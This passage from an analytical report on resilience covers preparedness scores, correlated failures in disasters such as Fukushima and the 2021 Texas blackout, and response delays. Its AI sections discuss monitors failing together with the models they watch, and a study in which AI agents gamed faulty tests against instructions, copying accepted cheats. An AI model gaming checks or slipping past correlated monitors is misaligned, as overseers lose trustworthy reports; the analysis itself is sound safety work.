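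Suppose that Boyd and colleagues' estimate is right, that higher scores cause the lower mortality, and that deaths rise in proportion to the hazard. Ten more points on the Index would then cut 100 deaths to about 73. A pandemic virus could be about 36% more dangerous before deaths returned to 100, since 73 × 1.36 is roughly 100.

Ten points is a large improvement, about the difference between the average emerging economy and the average advanced one in Jang and colleagues' sample. If further gains helped at a similar rate, offsetting a doubled hazard would take a little over 20 points, nearly a third of the gap between the best and worst scores in 2019.

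These figures are averages, and individual countries differ widely from them. The correlation of −0.39 that Ledesma and colleagues found means the score accounts for about 15% of the variation in outcomes. That is enough to help charities decide where to fund laboratories, because across many countries they will be right more often than wrong. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether one country can absorb a more dangerous system, because the regulator is judging a single case and the score leaves out most of what determines the result.

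### Scores for AI

Nobody has yet used a major shock to test a score for AI resilience. The most developed proposal is Gandhi and colleagues' framework for scoring a country's defences. They say such assessments are for situations with little or no data on past responses, and they ask for evidence on how AI harms arise in practice so that others can choose better indicators.

Some of their suggestions would probably repeat the problems of the pandemic scores. One is to estimate a country's supply of cybersecurity professionals from its number of users on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The figure is easy to get and covers most of the world, but most programmers don't work in security. A country with many programmers is also likely to be rich and to have more software for criminals to attack. The count also can't show whether a regional hospital employs anyone who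 could rebuild its systems after an attack. If countries with more GitHub users suffered less from AI-assisted attacks, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was their programmers or their wealth.

Another of their indicators, how quickly organisations install software patches, is much more promising. It measures something defenders do, and a patch fixes the flaw that the attacker needs.

For biological risks, their trial assessment of Australia drew on the Global Health Security Index. They found it useful because it publishes its detailed results, whereas no cybersecurity index they could find did so in a helpful form. But Australia is an island by Boyd and colleagues' definition, and the overall score had no relationship with mortality on islands. Australia had one of the lowest age-adjusted death ratios in the world in the first two years of COVID-19, but closed borders may explain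 much of that, and they would do little against someone inside the country who used an AI model to make a pathogen. The Index can still help to find gaps even if it doesn't predict deaths.

AI regulators could test their scores properly for common attacks. They could publish the scores, wait for criminals to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and then compare how many organisations in each country suffered a break-in and how long their services were down. They would have to compare countries of similar wealth and allow for how often attackers targeted each one.

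It would also run into the reporting problem, because countries with better monitoring will find more break-ins and so look worse. Gandhi and colleagues suggest counting the number and severity of cyberattacks towards a country's vulnerability, but a high number might partly reflect companies that are good at noticing attacks. Epidemiologists could get around this by counting deaths from all causes. Cybersecurity has no equivalent figure, although the number of hours that hospitals or banks were out of service might come close.

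Even this much is impossible for an unfamiliar kind of harm until the first case occurs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested". Realistic exercises are the nearest substitute, if someone records how the responders perform. The pandemic scores suggest that knowing whether a country holds exercises isn't enough.

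## What happens when many defences fail together?

Even accurate scores for every safeguard would not show whether the safeguards can fail at the same time. One event can disable several defences that protect the same place, as when a flood ruins both a pump and its spare. An event can also strike so many places that neighbours who would normally help each other all need help at once. Large disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina in 2005, often do both.

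### Three safeguards and a shared cause

Suppose an AI developer has three safeguards against misuse: a filter on users' requests, a monitor that reads the model's answers, and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. Each one fails to stop a dangerous request once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times:

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

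Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that defeats all three. For example, attackers might write in a language that none of the developer's tools or staff handle well. That cause arises once in 1,000 times (1/10 × 1/100), and whenever it does, nothing stops the request. The safeguards' other failures still coincide now and then, but so rarely that they hardly affect the total:

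0.001 + 0.0000007 ≈ 0.001

The developer's defences now fail about a thousand times as often as the first calculation suggested. Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal this, because each would still fail one time in 100. The developer would have to send the same requests through all three safeguards and count how often all three fail on the same request.

Adding more safeguards doesn't help much either, if the shared cause defeats them too:

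| Number of safeguards | All fail together if independent | All fail together if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Removing half of the shared failures would reduce risk far more than adding a fourth safeguard. Shared failures are an extreme form of the covariance that the risk formula leaves out.

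Widespread events cause a different error, which is counting the same help several times. Suppose ten towns have ten rescue crews each, and a bad earthquake creates work for 50 crews in every town it hits. If it hits one town, the others can send the 40 more crews needed. Every town's emergency plan can therefore truthfully list 100 crews. But if the earthquake hits all ten towns, they need 500 crews and have only 100.

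### Fukushima, 2011

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling pumps need electricity. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had two power sources, transmission lines from outside and emergency diesel generators on site. It lost both on 11 March 2011. Suzuki (2026), in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*, describes how a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant's seawall. Power towers had collapsed, cutting off the outside supply, and seawater flooded the underground switchboard and emergency generator. Three reactors melted down within about a week.

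When Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its design guidelines in 1990, it explicitly ruled out the need to consider a prolonged loss of AC power, according to the civilian-led Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident. That would be reasonable if outside power lines and backup generators failed independently, since both would then very rarely be out for long at the same time. But at Fukushima, one earthquake brought down the lines and caused the tsunami that flooded the generators. More generators in the same basement would not have helped, and even a working generator needs a switchboard to deliver its power.

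Japan's parliament set up NAIIC, the first independent commission in its history, to investigate the Fukushima accident. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) reports that after more than 1,000 interviews, the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The commission blamed a mindset shared by industry and government, including a reluctance to question authority. A regulator is supposed to catch the operator's mistakes, but this one had made the same mistake, so it would have been wrong to count it as a separate layer of protection.

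### Texas, 2021

Power plants seldom break down at the same time in ordinary weather, so an electricity grid can manage with a modest reserve. If a grid had 100 equal plants and each was independently out of action one day in ten, about ten would be down on a typical day. More than 20 would very rarely be down at once, and half of them practically never would.

In February 2021, during a severe cold spell, the Texas grid operator lost nearly half its available generating capacity over two days, according to S&P Global (2021). The official inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), also covers neighbouring states. Across the whole area, 1,045 generating units had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failures to start, according to FERC's presentation *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

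The cold disrupted the power plants and their fuel supply at the same time. FERC found that freezing equipment caused 44.2% of the unplanned outages and fuel problems caused another 31.4%. More than half of the affected units ran on natural gas, and gas production in Texas fell 70.1% below its January average.

Gas and electricity also depended on each other. Gas facilities need power, and power losses caused 21.5% of the decline in gas production, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Some of those losses may have come from downed lines, and others from blackouts that the grid operator ordered to save the grid. The operator ordered 20,000 megawatts of blackouts in all, and over 4.5 million Texans went without electricity, some for up to four days, according to Urgent Communications' *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. These emergency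 blackouts may therefore have cut off some of the fuel that the power plants needed.

Most of the frozen Texas units also failed in conditions that their owners said they could withstand, unlike Malmö's sewers, which failed in a storm far worse than the city was used to. Of the outages caused by freezing, 81% happened at temperatures above the unit's stated design limit. The affected units had about 63,000 megawatts of capacity, and more than 20 power plants in Texas had no plan for winter weather, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. Anyone relying on the stated limits would have overestimated the grid's capacity even before considering how many plants might fail together.

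### Türkiye, 2023

After two destructive earthquakes in 1999, Türkiye built "some of the most robust national disaster response capacities" in the world, according to *After Action Review 2023 Türkiye and Syria Earthquakes* (Eike, 2024). It had a national disaster agency, AFAD, and four internationally classified search and rescue teams, and it hosted an international earthquake exercise in 2022. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more struck southern Türkiye nine hours apart. They killed 50,783 people in Türkiye and 8,476 in Syria.

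Türkiye's response plan gave every province a list of others that would help it. For Hatay, the province with the most collapsed buildings, the first group was Adana, Osmaniye, Kahramanmaraş, Gaziantep and Kilis. *Emergency response, and community impact* (Şenol Balaban, Doğulu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the earthquakes damaged all five. A second group contained three more provinces, and of the eight, only Mersin was not on the official lists of affected provinces. The damage was uneven, so some of the others could still send help. For instance, only 18 buildings had collapsed in Adana, compared with 3,746 in Kahramanmaraş.

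The planners had prepared for a single shock whose effects would fade with distance. On that assumption, it made sense to choose neighbours as helpers because they could arrive soonest. But when the earthquakes struck in February 2023, the neighbours chosen to help Hatay were digging out their own people. The earthquakes also destroyed or badly damaged several of Hatay's hospitals.

There would have been too few responders even if all of them had been at work. AFAD had 7,300 staff, and 18,150 buildings collapsed, about two and a half for each employee. Şenol Balaban and colleagues count 29,622 search and rescue workers, including soldiers, police, firefighters, volunteers and foreign teams, which is fewer than two per collapsed building.

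By contrast, an earthquake in 2020 brought down only three buildings in the centre of Elazığ. Gürsel Erol, an opposition member of parliament, told the parliamentary inquiry that clearing them took a week even though "the whole state" had come to help, according to the inquiry's minutes in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2023). Erol also said that in 2023, AFAD crews from other provinces had nowhere to sleep or eat, while the military police's rescuers could return to their barracks each night. Other members of the inquiry described AFAD's work more favourably, so this may not have been true everywhere.

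Foreign rescue teams did not depend on the damaged region, but they had to travel a long way, and the first landed about 22 hours after the first earthquake. The 11,320 foreign rescuers saved around 300 people, or about one for every 38 rescuers.

People still disagree about why the response fell short. AFAD's chapter in Eike's review presents the operation as a success, but concedes that the disaster far exceeded the staff and equipment available. Duvar English's *We were not late, but disaster was too big* reports that AFAD's chair defended the agency's speed, but also that parts of the region, including Hatay, had no government help for the first few days. Hürriyet Daily News' *Country not ready for big tremor* reports that the parliamentary inquiry concluded the country had not been ready and its institutions had failed to coordinate.

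Kadirbeyoğlu (2026) argues that an increasingly centralised and authoritarian government contributed to the trouble, along with a lack of resources, by weakening institutions and constraining experts and civil society. If she is right, some of the correlation between failures arose because formally separate bodies depended on the same central government, and buying more equipment for each of them would not have removed that dependence.

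### One model in many places

AI can create both kinds of correlation. When many organisations rely on one model, a trick that works against one of them will probably work against the rest. Ordinary software can already fail across many organisations at once, as it did after CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in this year, and a national team can help up to 20 of them. If the hospitals use different defences that fail independently, about ten will suffer a break-in, and the team can almost certainly help them all. If they use the same AI system and share all its flaws, there is a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average number of break-ins is still ten, but if all 1,000 hospitals are broken into, 980 will get no help.

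Defences can also fail together when a monitor resembles the model it watches. Developers increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. If both learned from similar data, the checker may accept the model's wrong answers. If the checker is a copy of the model, the same deceptive text might fool both. A developer who counts them as two independent safeguards overestimates their protection, as someone would by counting two generators in the same basement as independent.

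### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to use models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

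| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and designs differed. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone who didn't know the right one. The figures also leave out how often two models both get the same question wrong, which a developer would need for the common-cause calculation. Still, shared mistakes can distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.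 Some judges overrated models from their own company even more. These were exam questions, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a monitor is looking for misuse.

They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, around 20% got none, because the models often rejected the same applicants. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since certain applicants are unsuitable. But applicants still had far fewer than 20 separate chances, even though the firms used a mixture of models.

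*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures shared error more directly. It compares forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which stayed almost the same after excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

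These correlations determine how much a second or third opinion is worth. If three forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of them is r, the typical error of their average forecast is this fraction of one forecaster's error:

√((1 + 2r) / 3)

If three forecasters' errors are uncorrelated, consulting all three instead of one cuts the typical error by 42%. At a correlation of 0.2, which is normal for people, the reduction is 32%, and at 0.77 it is only 8%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Kim and colleagues' results give little reason to expect newer, more accurate models to be more independent.

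### When AI agents copy each other

AI systems can also fail together because one imitates another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway.

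When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose three agents each have a 7% chance of cheating and decide independently. All three will cheat about 0.03% of the time. If each has seen a cheat accepted and its chance of cheating rises to 94%, all three will cheat about 83% of the time. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal this risk.

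The contrast was smaller in another of the experiments, where 44% of agents running the same model cheated without seeing an accepted cheat and 96% cheated after seeing one. The results depended heavily on a single sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the 68 agents that worked alone and read this sentence, 30 cheated.

An accepted cheat made every OpenAI model in the study more likely to cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This difference may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

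In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would be an excellent score for a safeguard. But 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the team's records went on to cheat, even though nearly all the records showed that the reviewer had rejected it.

Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

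In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often one would arise in real use. The agents were also writing code, not supervising anyone, and monitors might not copy each other's lapses in the same way. The study's main lesson for oversight is that a developer who plans to rely on a team of agents needs to test them as a team, with some members already misbehaving.

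### What diversity and separation cost

Separating agents can restore some independence. In Vaid's experiments, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% of the time for agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so separation removed most of the effect. However, agents share records to build on each other's work, and a developer who stops this sharing loses that benefit.

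Warnings require fewer resources. With one cheater in the records and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But those records did not mark the cheat as accepted. When the records did mark it as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which somebody has to write and keep secret.

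Using a monitor from a different supplier reduces shared errors, but sometimes only slightly. In Kim and colleagues' larger collection of models, sharing a company and a basic design raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 14 percentage points. In the smaller collection, sharing a company raised agreement by only about 2 points. Because the most accurate models tend to share the most errors, a developer may have to accept a weaker monitor to get a more independent one.

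A less accurate monitor can protect a developer better than a more accurate one if its misses are unrelated to those of the existing filter. Suppose the filter misses 10 of every 100 attacks. A monitor much like it misses only 5, but the filter misses those 5 too, so they get past both. A cruder monitor of a different kind misses 20 of every 100, but it would miss only about 2 of the 10 that get past the filter. However, a cruder monitor may raise more false alarms, and two different systems take more work to maintain than two similar ones.

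Physical defences involve the same kind of trade-off. A generator on a hill is safer from a tsunami than one in the basement beside the reactor, but it needs a longer cable, which an earthquake might cut. Pairing Hatay with provinces hundreds of kilometres away would make one earthquake less likely to hit them all, but in an ordinary earthquake crews from those provinces would arrive later than crews from neighbouring ones. A planner could pay for both nearby and distant helpers, but much of that capacity would sit idle in most years, and a government looking for savings could easily mistake it for waste.

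## What happens when harm spreads faster than the response?

A rescue crew from a distant province may be as skilled as a local one, but it arrives later. Most capacity scores measure how much a response can do, but not how soon it can start. When harm grows quickly, how soon a response starts can matter more than its size.

### What a delay costs

Suppose harm doubles every d days, as it might when malicious software copies itself from one network to the next. After a delay of T days, one unit of harm has grown to:

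2^(T/d)

If harm starts at one unit and doubles daily, it reaches 2^6 = 64 units when help takes six days to arrive, but only 2^3 = 8 when help takes three. Doubling the size of the team doesn't reduce the 64 units of harm done before it arrives unless the team also gets there sooner.

If harm doubles every day and reaches 64 units after six days, a team that arrives then has to undo 64 units a day just to stop the harm growing. A team that arrives after three days has to undo only eight a day. Doubling the size of the team therefore makes up for only one extra day of delay.

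Speed can also be part of what makes one system more hazardous than another. If a new system spreads harm twice as fast, the same delays cost far more:

| Delay | Harm doubles every day | Harm doubles every 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 8 | 64 |
| 6 days | 64 | 4,096 |

Responders would have to start in three days instead of six to keep harm at 64 units. Hiring more responders would achieve that only if a staff shortage caused the delay.

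The doubling rule applies best to the early stages of a harm, because growth slows as the harm runs out of people or computers to reach. The delay starts when the harm does, even if nobody notices, and some AI incidents have gone undetected for weeks. Places that a harm reaches late can look well prepared until it arrives, which is partly why the link between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths changed sign over time.

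### A backlog that grows at a constant ratio

Even when harm doesn't spread by itself, danger can build up because problems arrive faster than people can deal with them. If researchers find 100 software flaws each week and programmers fix 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. If both figures double, programmers still fix 80% of the flaws, but the backlog grows by 40 a week (200 − 160).

After a year, there are 2,080 unfixed flaws instead of 1,040. The formula that divides by capacity would give the same result as before, because hazard and capacity have both doubled. The average wait for a fix also stays the same, since the team works twice as fast. But attackers need only one suitable flaw, and they now have twice as many to choose from.

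### Valencia, October 2024

Flash floods don't double neatly, but they leave very little time to respond. Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had forecast the storm that hit the province of Valencia days in advance, and the University of Valencia cancelled its classes the evening before. Official records and alerts give the following sequence for 29 October 2024:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 7.30 a.m. | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for part of the province |
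| About noon | The river authority reports high water in the Poyo ravine, which runs through towns south of the city |
| Shortly after 3 p.m. | The regional government asks for the army's emergency unit to help around Utiel, an inland town |
| 5 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets |
| 6.43 p.m. | The river authority emails that the flow in the ravine has reached 1,686 cubic metres per second |
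| 6.55 p.m. | The gauge records 2,282 cubic metres per second, its last reading before the flood destroys it |
| 8.11 p.m. | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones across the province |

About 230 people died in the province. Rescuers were already working around Utiel in the afternoon, but many people in the towns along the ravine received no official phone warning until water was in the streets.

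More than twelve and a half hours passed between the red warning and the phone alert. Part of the delay came from the monitoring. The flow in the ravine fell during the early afternoon, and the river authority sent no further email about it until 6.43 p.m., by which time the flow had risen enormously. The committee was also worried about a dam elsewhere. But another 88 minutes passed before the alert, which told people to avoid travelling but didn't tell them to go upstairs. Many of the victims died on ground floors or in garages. An investigating judge later called the alert late and its content mistaken.

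An assessor scoring Valencia beforehand would have found a good weather service, river gauges, a military rescue unit and a system for alerting every phone in the province. The alert system worked once someone used it.

### Central Texas, July 2025

The flood on the Guadalupe River in Texas was even faster, and it came at night on a holiday weekend. The times below come mainly from the US National Weather Service, river gauges and emergency radio recordings.

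| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.18 p.m., 3 July | The Weather Service issues a flood watch for an area that includes Kerr County |
| 1.14 a.m., 4 July | It issues a flash flood warning, which triggers alerts on mobile phones |
| 4.03 a.m. | It declares a flash flood emergency, its most serious category |
| 4.22 a.m. | A firefighter asks the county to send its own phone alert to residents of Hunt, a riverside community; the dispatcher says a supervisor must approve it |
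| About 4.35 a.m. | The gauge at Hunt reads more than 29 feet (9 metres) and then stops reporting; the river peaks at about 37.5 feet |

More than 130 people died across central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. They included 27 campers and counsellors from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp. Local crews and neighbours began rescuing people before dawn. A Coast Guard helicopter set out in the morning, but because of storms, a flight that should have taken about an hour took several.

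The forecasters sent the first phone alert more than three hours before the last reading at Hunt. Most of that time passed before the warning reached the people who needed to move. Many were asleep, and mobile reception along the river was poor. The county had no flood sirens there, having failed to get a grant for a warning system years earlier. The county's emergency coordinator was ill and asleep until about 5.30 a.m., the coordinator told state legislators. Some residents received the county's own alert about an hour after the firefighter's request, and others only later in the morning.

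More helicopters would have saved few of the people the river swept away before dawn, but a siren, or a dispatcher with the authority to send the alert, might have saved many more.

A cyclone leaves much more room for mistakes. Forecasters can usually follow it for days before it reaches land, so losing an hour is rarely fatal, and volunteers like Bangladesh's have time to go back to people who refused to leave at first. But those days are useless if nobody passes the warning on, as Myanmar's experience with Cyclone Nargis showed.

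### The race to repair software in 2026

Defenders have more time to respond to a software flaw than to a flash flood, but AI has greatly increased the number of flaws they have to deal with. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

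Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes the terms. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations at the launch and about 150 more in June. Independent researchers and companies controlled from China or Russia got no access. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that Anthropic reorganised its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October.

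Partners fix many flaws in their own products without saying who or what found them, so outsiders can follow only part of the work. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
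|---|---|---|
| Projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled while the backlog tripled. Anthropic reported an average of about 149 flaws a week over this period, and project maintainers patched about 23. The true backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows of and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports. But a patch doesn't protect users until they install it, and Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has a repair, according to *About this dashboard*.

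### Where the work piles up

The reported flaws are a small part of what the models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of flaws found at 37,966 on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since 8 September, the number found had grown by 11,813 and the number marked as fixed by 15.

Figures from VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, make the repair record look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's public ledger lists 217 findings as "fixed", but projects have released repairs for 629, whether or not their maintainers replied to the report. Many of the 37,966 findings may also turn out to be harmless. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% are real applies only to the 6,376 (about 17%) that outside security firms had checked.

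Checking the findings takes up much of the time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". A better model would add to the backlog unless it could also do the checking.

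Anthropic has partly dealt with this by sending nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. Of those, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

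Meanwhile, other people are finding the same flaws. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find it first. That person could be an attacker, who no longer needs special access or much skill. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a serious flaw in six hours, in an add-on used by more than 40,000 websites.

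Anthropic has responded by shortening the time it allows before making a flaw public, from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). A tighter deadline may persuade a company with spare programmers to fix flaws sooner, but it doesn't give a volunteer with 40 unread reports any more time to work on them. If the volunteer misses the deadline, attackers will learn about a flaw that nobody has repaired.

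Users also have more repairs to install. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed worldwide in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. Microsoft repaired a record 622 in its monthly release in July. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws Mythos had found, which a small hospital could not do. Hendrix and Faler also suggest that hurried repairs contributed to a series of technology outages in November, although the evidence for most of those outages is thin. Moody's found that even flaws criminals are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

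### Evidence that AI speeds up the defence

The open-source figures leave out the organisations with the most programmers, which have done much better. Mosk compared Glasswing's large corporate partners with Chinese technology companies, which had AI tools but not Mythos. After the launch, the partners more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese companies. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer to repair the flaws that people reported to them, so repair kept up with detection at these companies.

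Mosk also looked at whether attackers used the extra information. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese companies. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using when the public first heard of them, which are especially dangerous because there may be no patch yet.

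This is good news, but it doesn't show that attacks became less common. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If companies then disclose 2,500 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls to 0.56%, close to the fall Mosk found. The actual number of exploited flaws also stayed about the same, so the study shows that the partners found many more flaws without giving attackers more to use. Attackers might have exploited more flaws in 2026 if the partners had not found them first.

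Mosk's comparison has other limits. Anthropic chose its partners, and Chinese companies disclose flaws under different rules, although Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch. The study also can't show whether users installed the patches.

Other companies' software may have benefited too. Independent researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They seem to have moved to software where they faced less competition from Mythos.

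The evidence for faster detection goes beyond Glasswing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025.

The evidence on repair is more limited, but it suggests that the open-source backlog isn't inevitable. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how serious those issues were or how much of the repair AI did, but Anthropic employs the people who make the repairs and can set their priorities. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search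 that checks each finding and gathers proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported to 15 projects.

These results make a general score for "cyber capacity" hard for a regulator to interpret. The same model reached Microsoft and small volunteer projects in the same year, but many of the volunteers, unlike Microsoft, could not turn the model's findings into repairs.

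### Abilities that double in months

Much of this will change as models improve, and they are improving faster than most institutions can. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon" by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimating the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

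At that pace, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6)) and about a thousandfold in three. If an agency took six months to recruit a specialist, models' time horizons would triple in the meantime. Training a beginner to the level of the professionals METR times would take even longer, since they have about five years of relevant experience on average. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal to a law in force. Legislators can move faster after a disaster, but that is too late for the people it killed. The governor of Texas signed new laws on camp safety and flood sirens two months after people drowned in the Guadalupe flood.

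The doubling time is fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that error would mean models cross any given threshold only about four months earlier or later, so it is a smaller problem for a regulator than it sounds.

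Estimates differ more for real work. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and results a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, so abilities in messy real work may be doubling more slowly than METR's figure suggests.

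A time horizon measures a model's ability, not the hazard it poses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it reflects how difficult a task is rather than how long a model can act on its own. How much harm a model could do also depends on what it is inclined to do, who can use it and which requests it refuses. Successive doublings of the time horizon are not equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

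So the delay rule shouldn't treat METR's 3.6 months as the doubling time for harm from AI, since some of the new ability goes to defenders, as it did at Glasswing's partners. But a regulator can use the figure to estimate how quickly an assessment goes out of date. If officials judge that hospitals can cope with today's models and then take a year to approve a release, they may be relying on tests against models with a tenth of the new model's time horizon.

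Fixing some delays doesn't require new staff or laws. Before a release, a regulator and a developer can agree on who may order the model offline, what evidence that person needs, and who acts if that person is asleep. In Kerr County, a firefighter had seen the water and a dispatcher could reach the alert system, but the county had not given the dispatcher permission to use it.

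## Does more protection lead people to accept more hazard?

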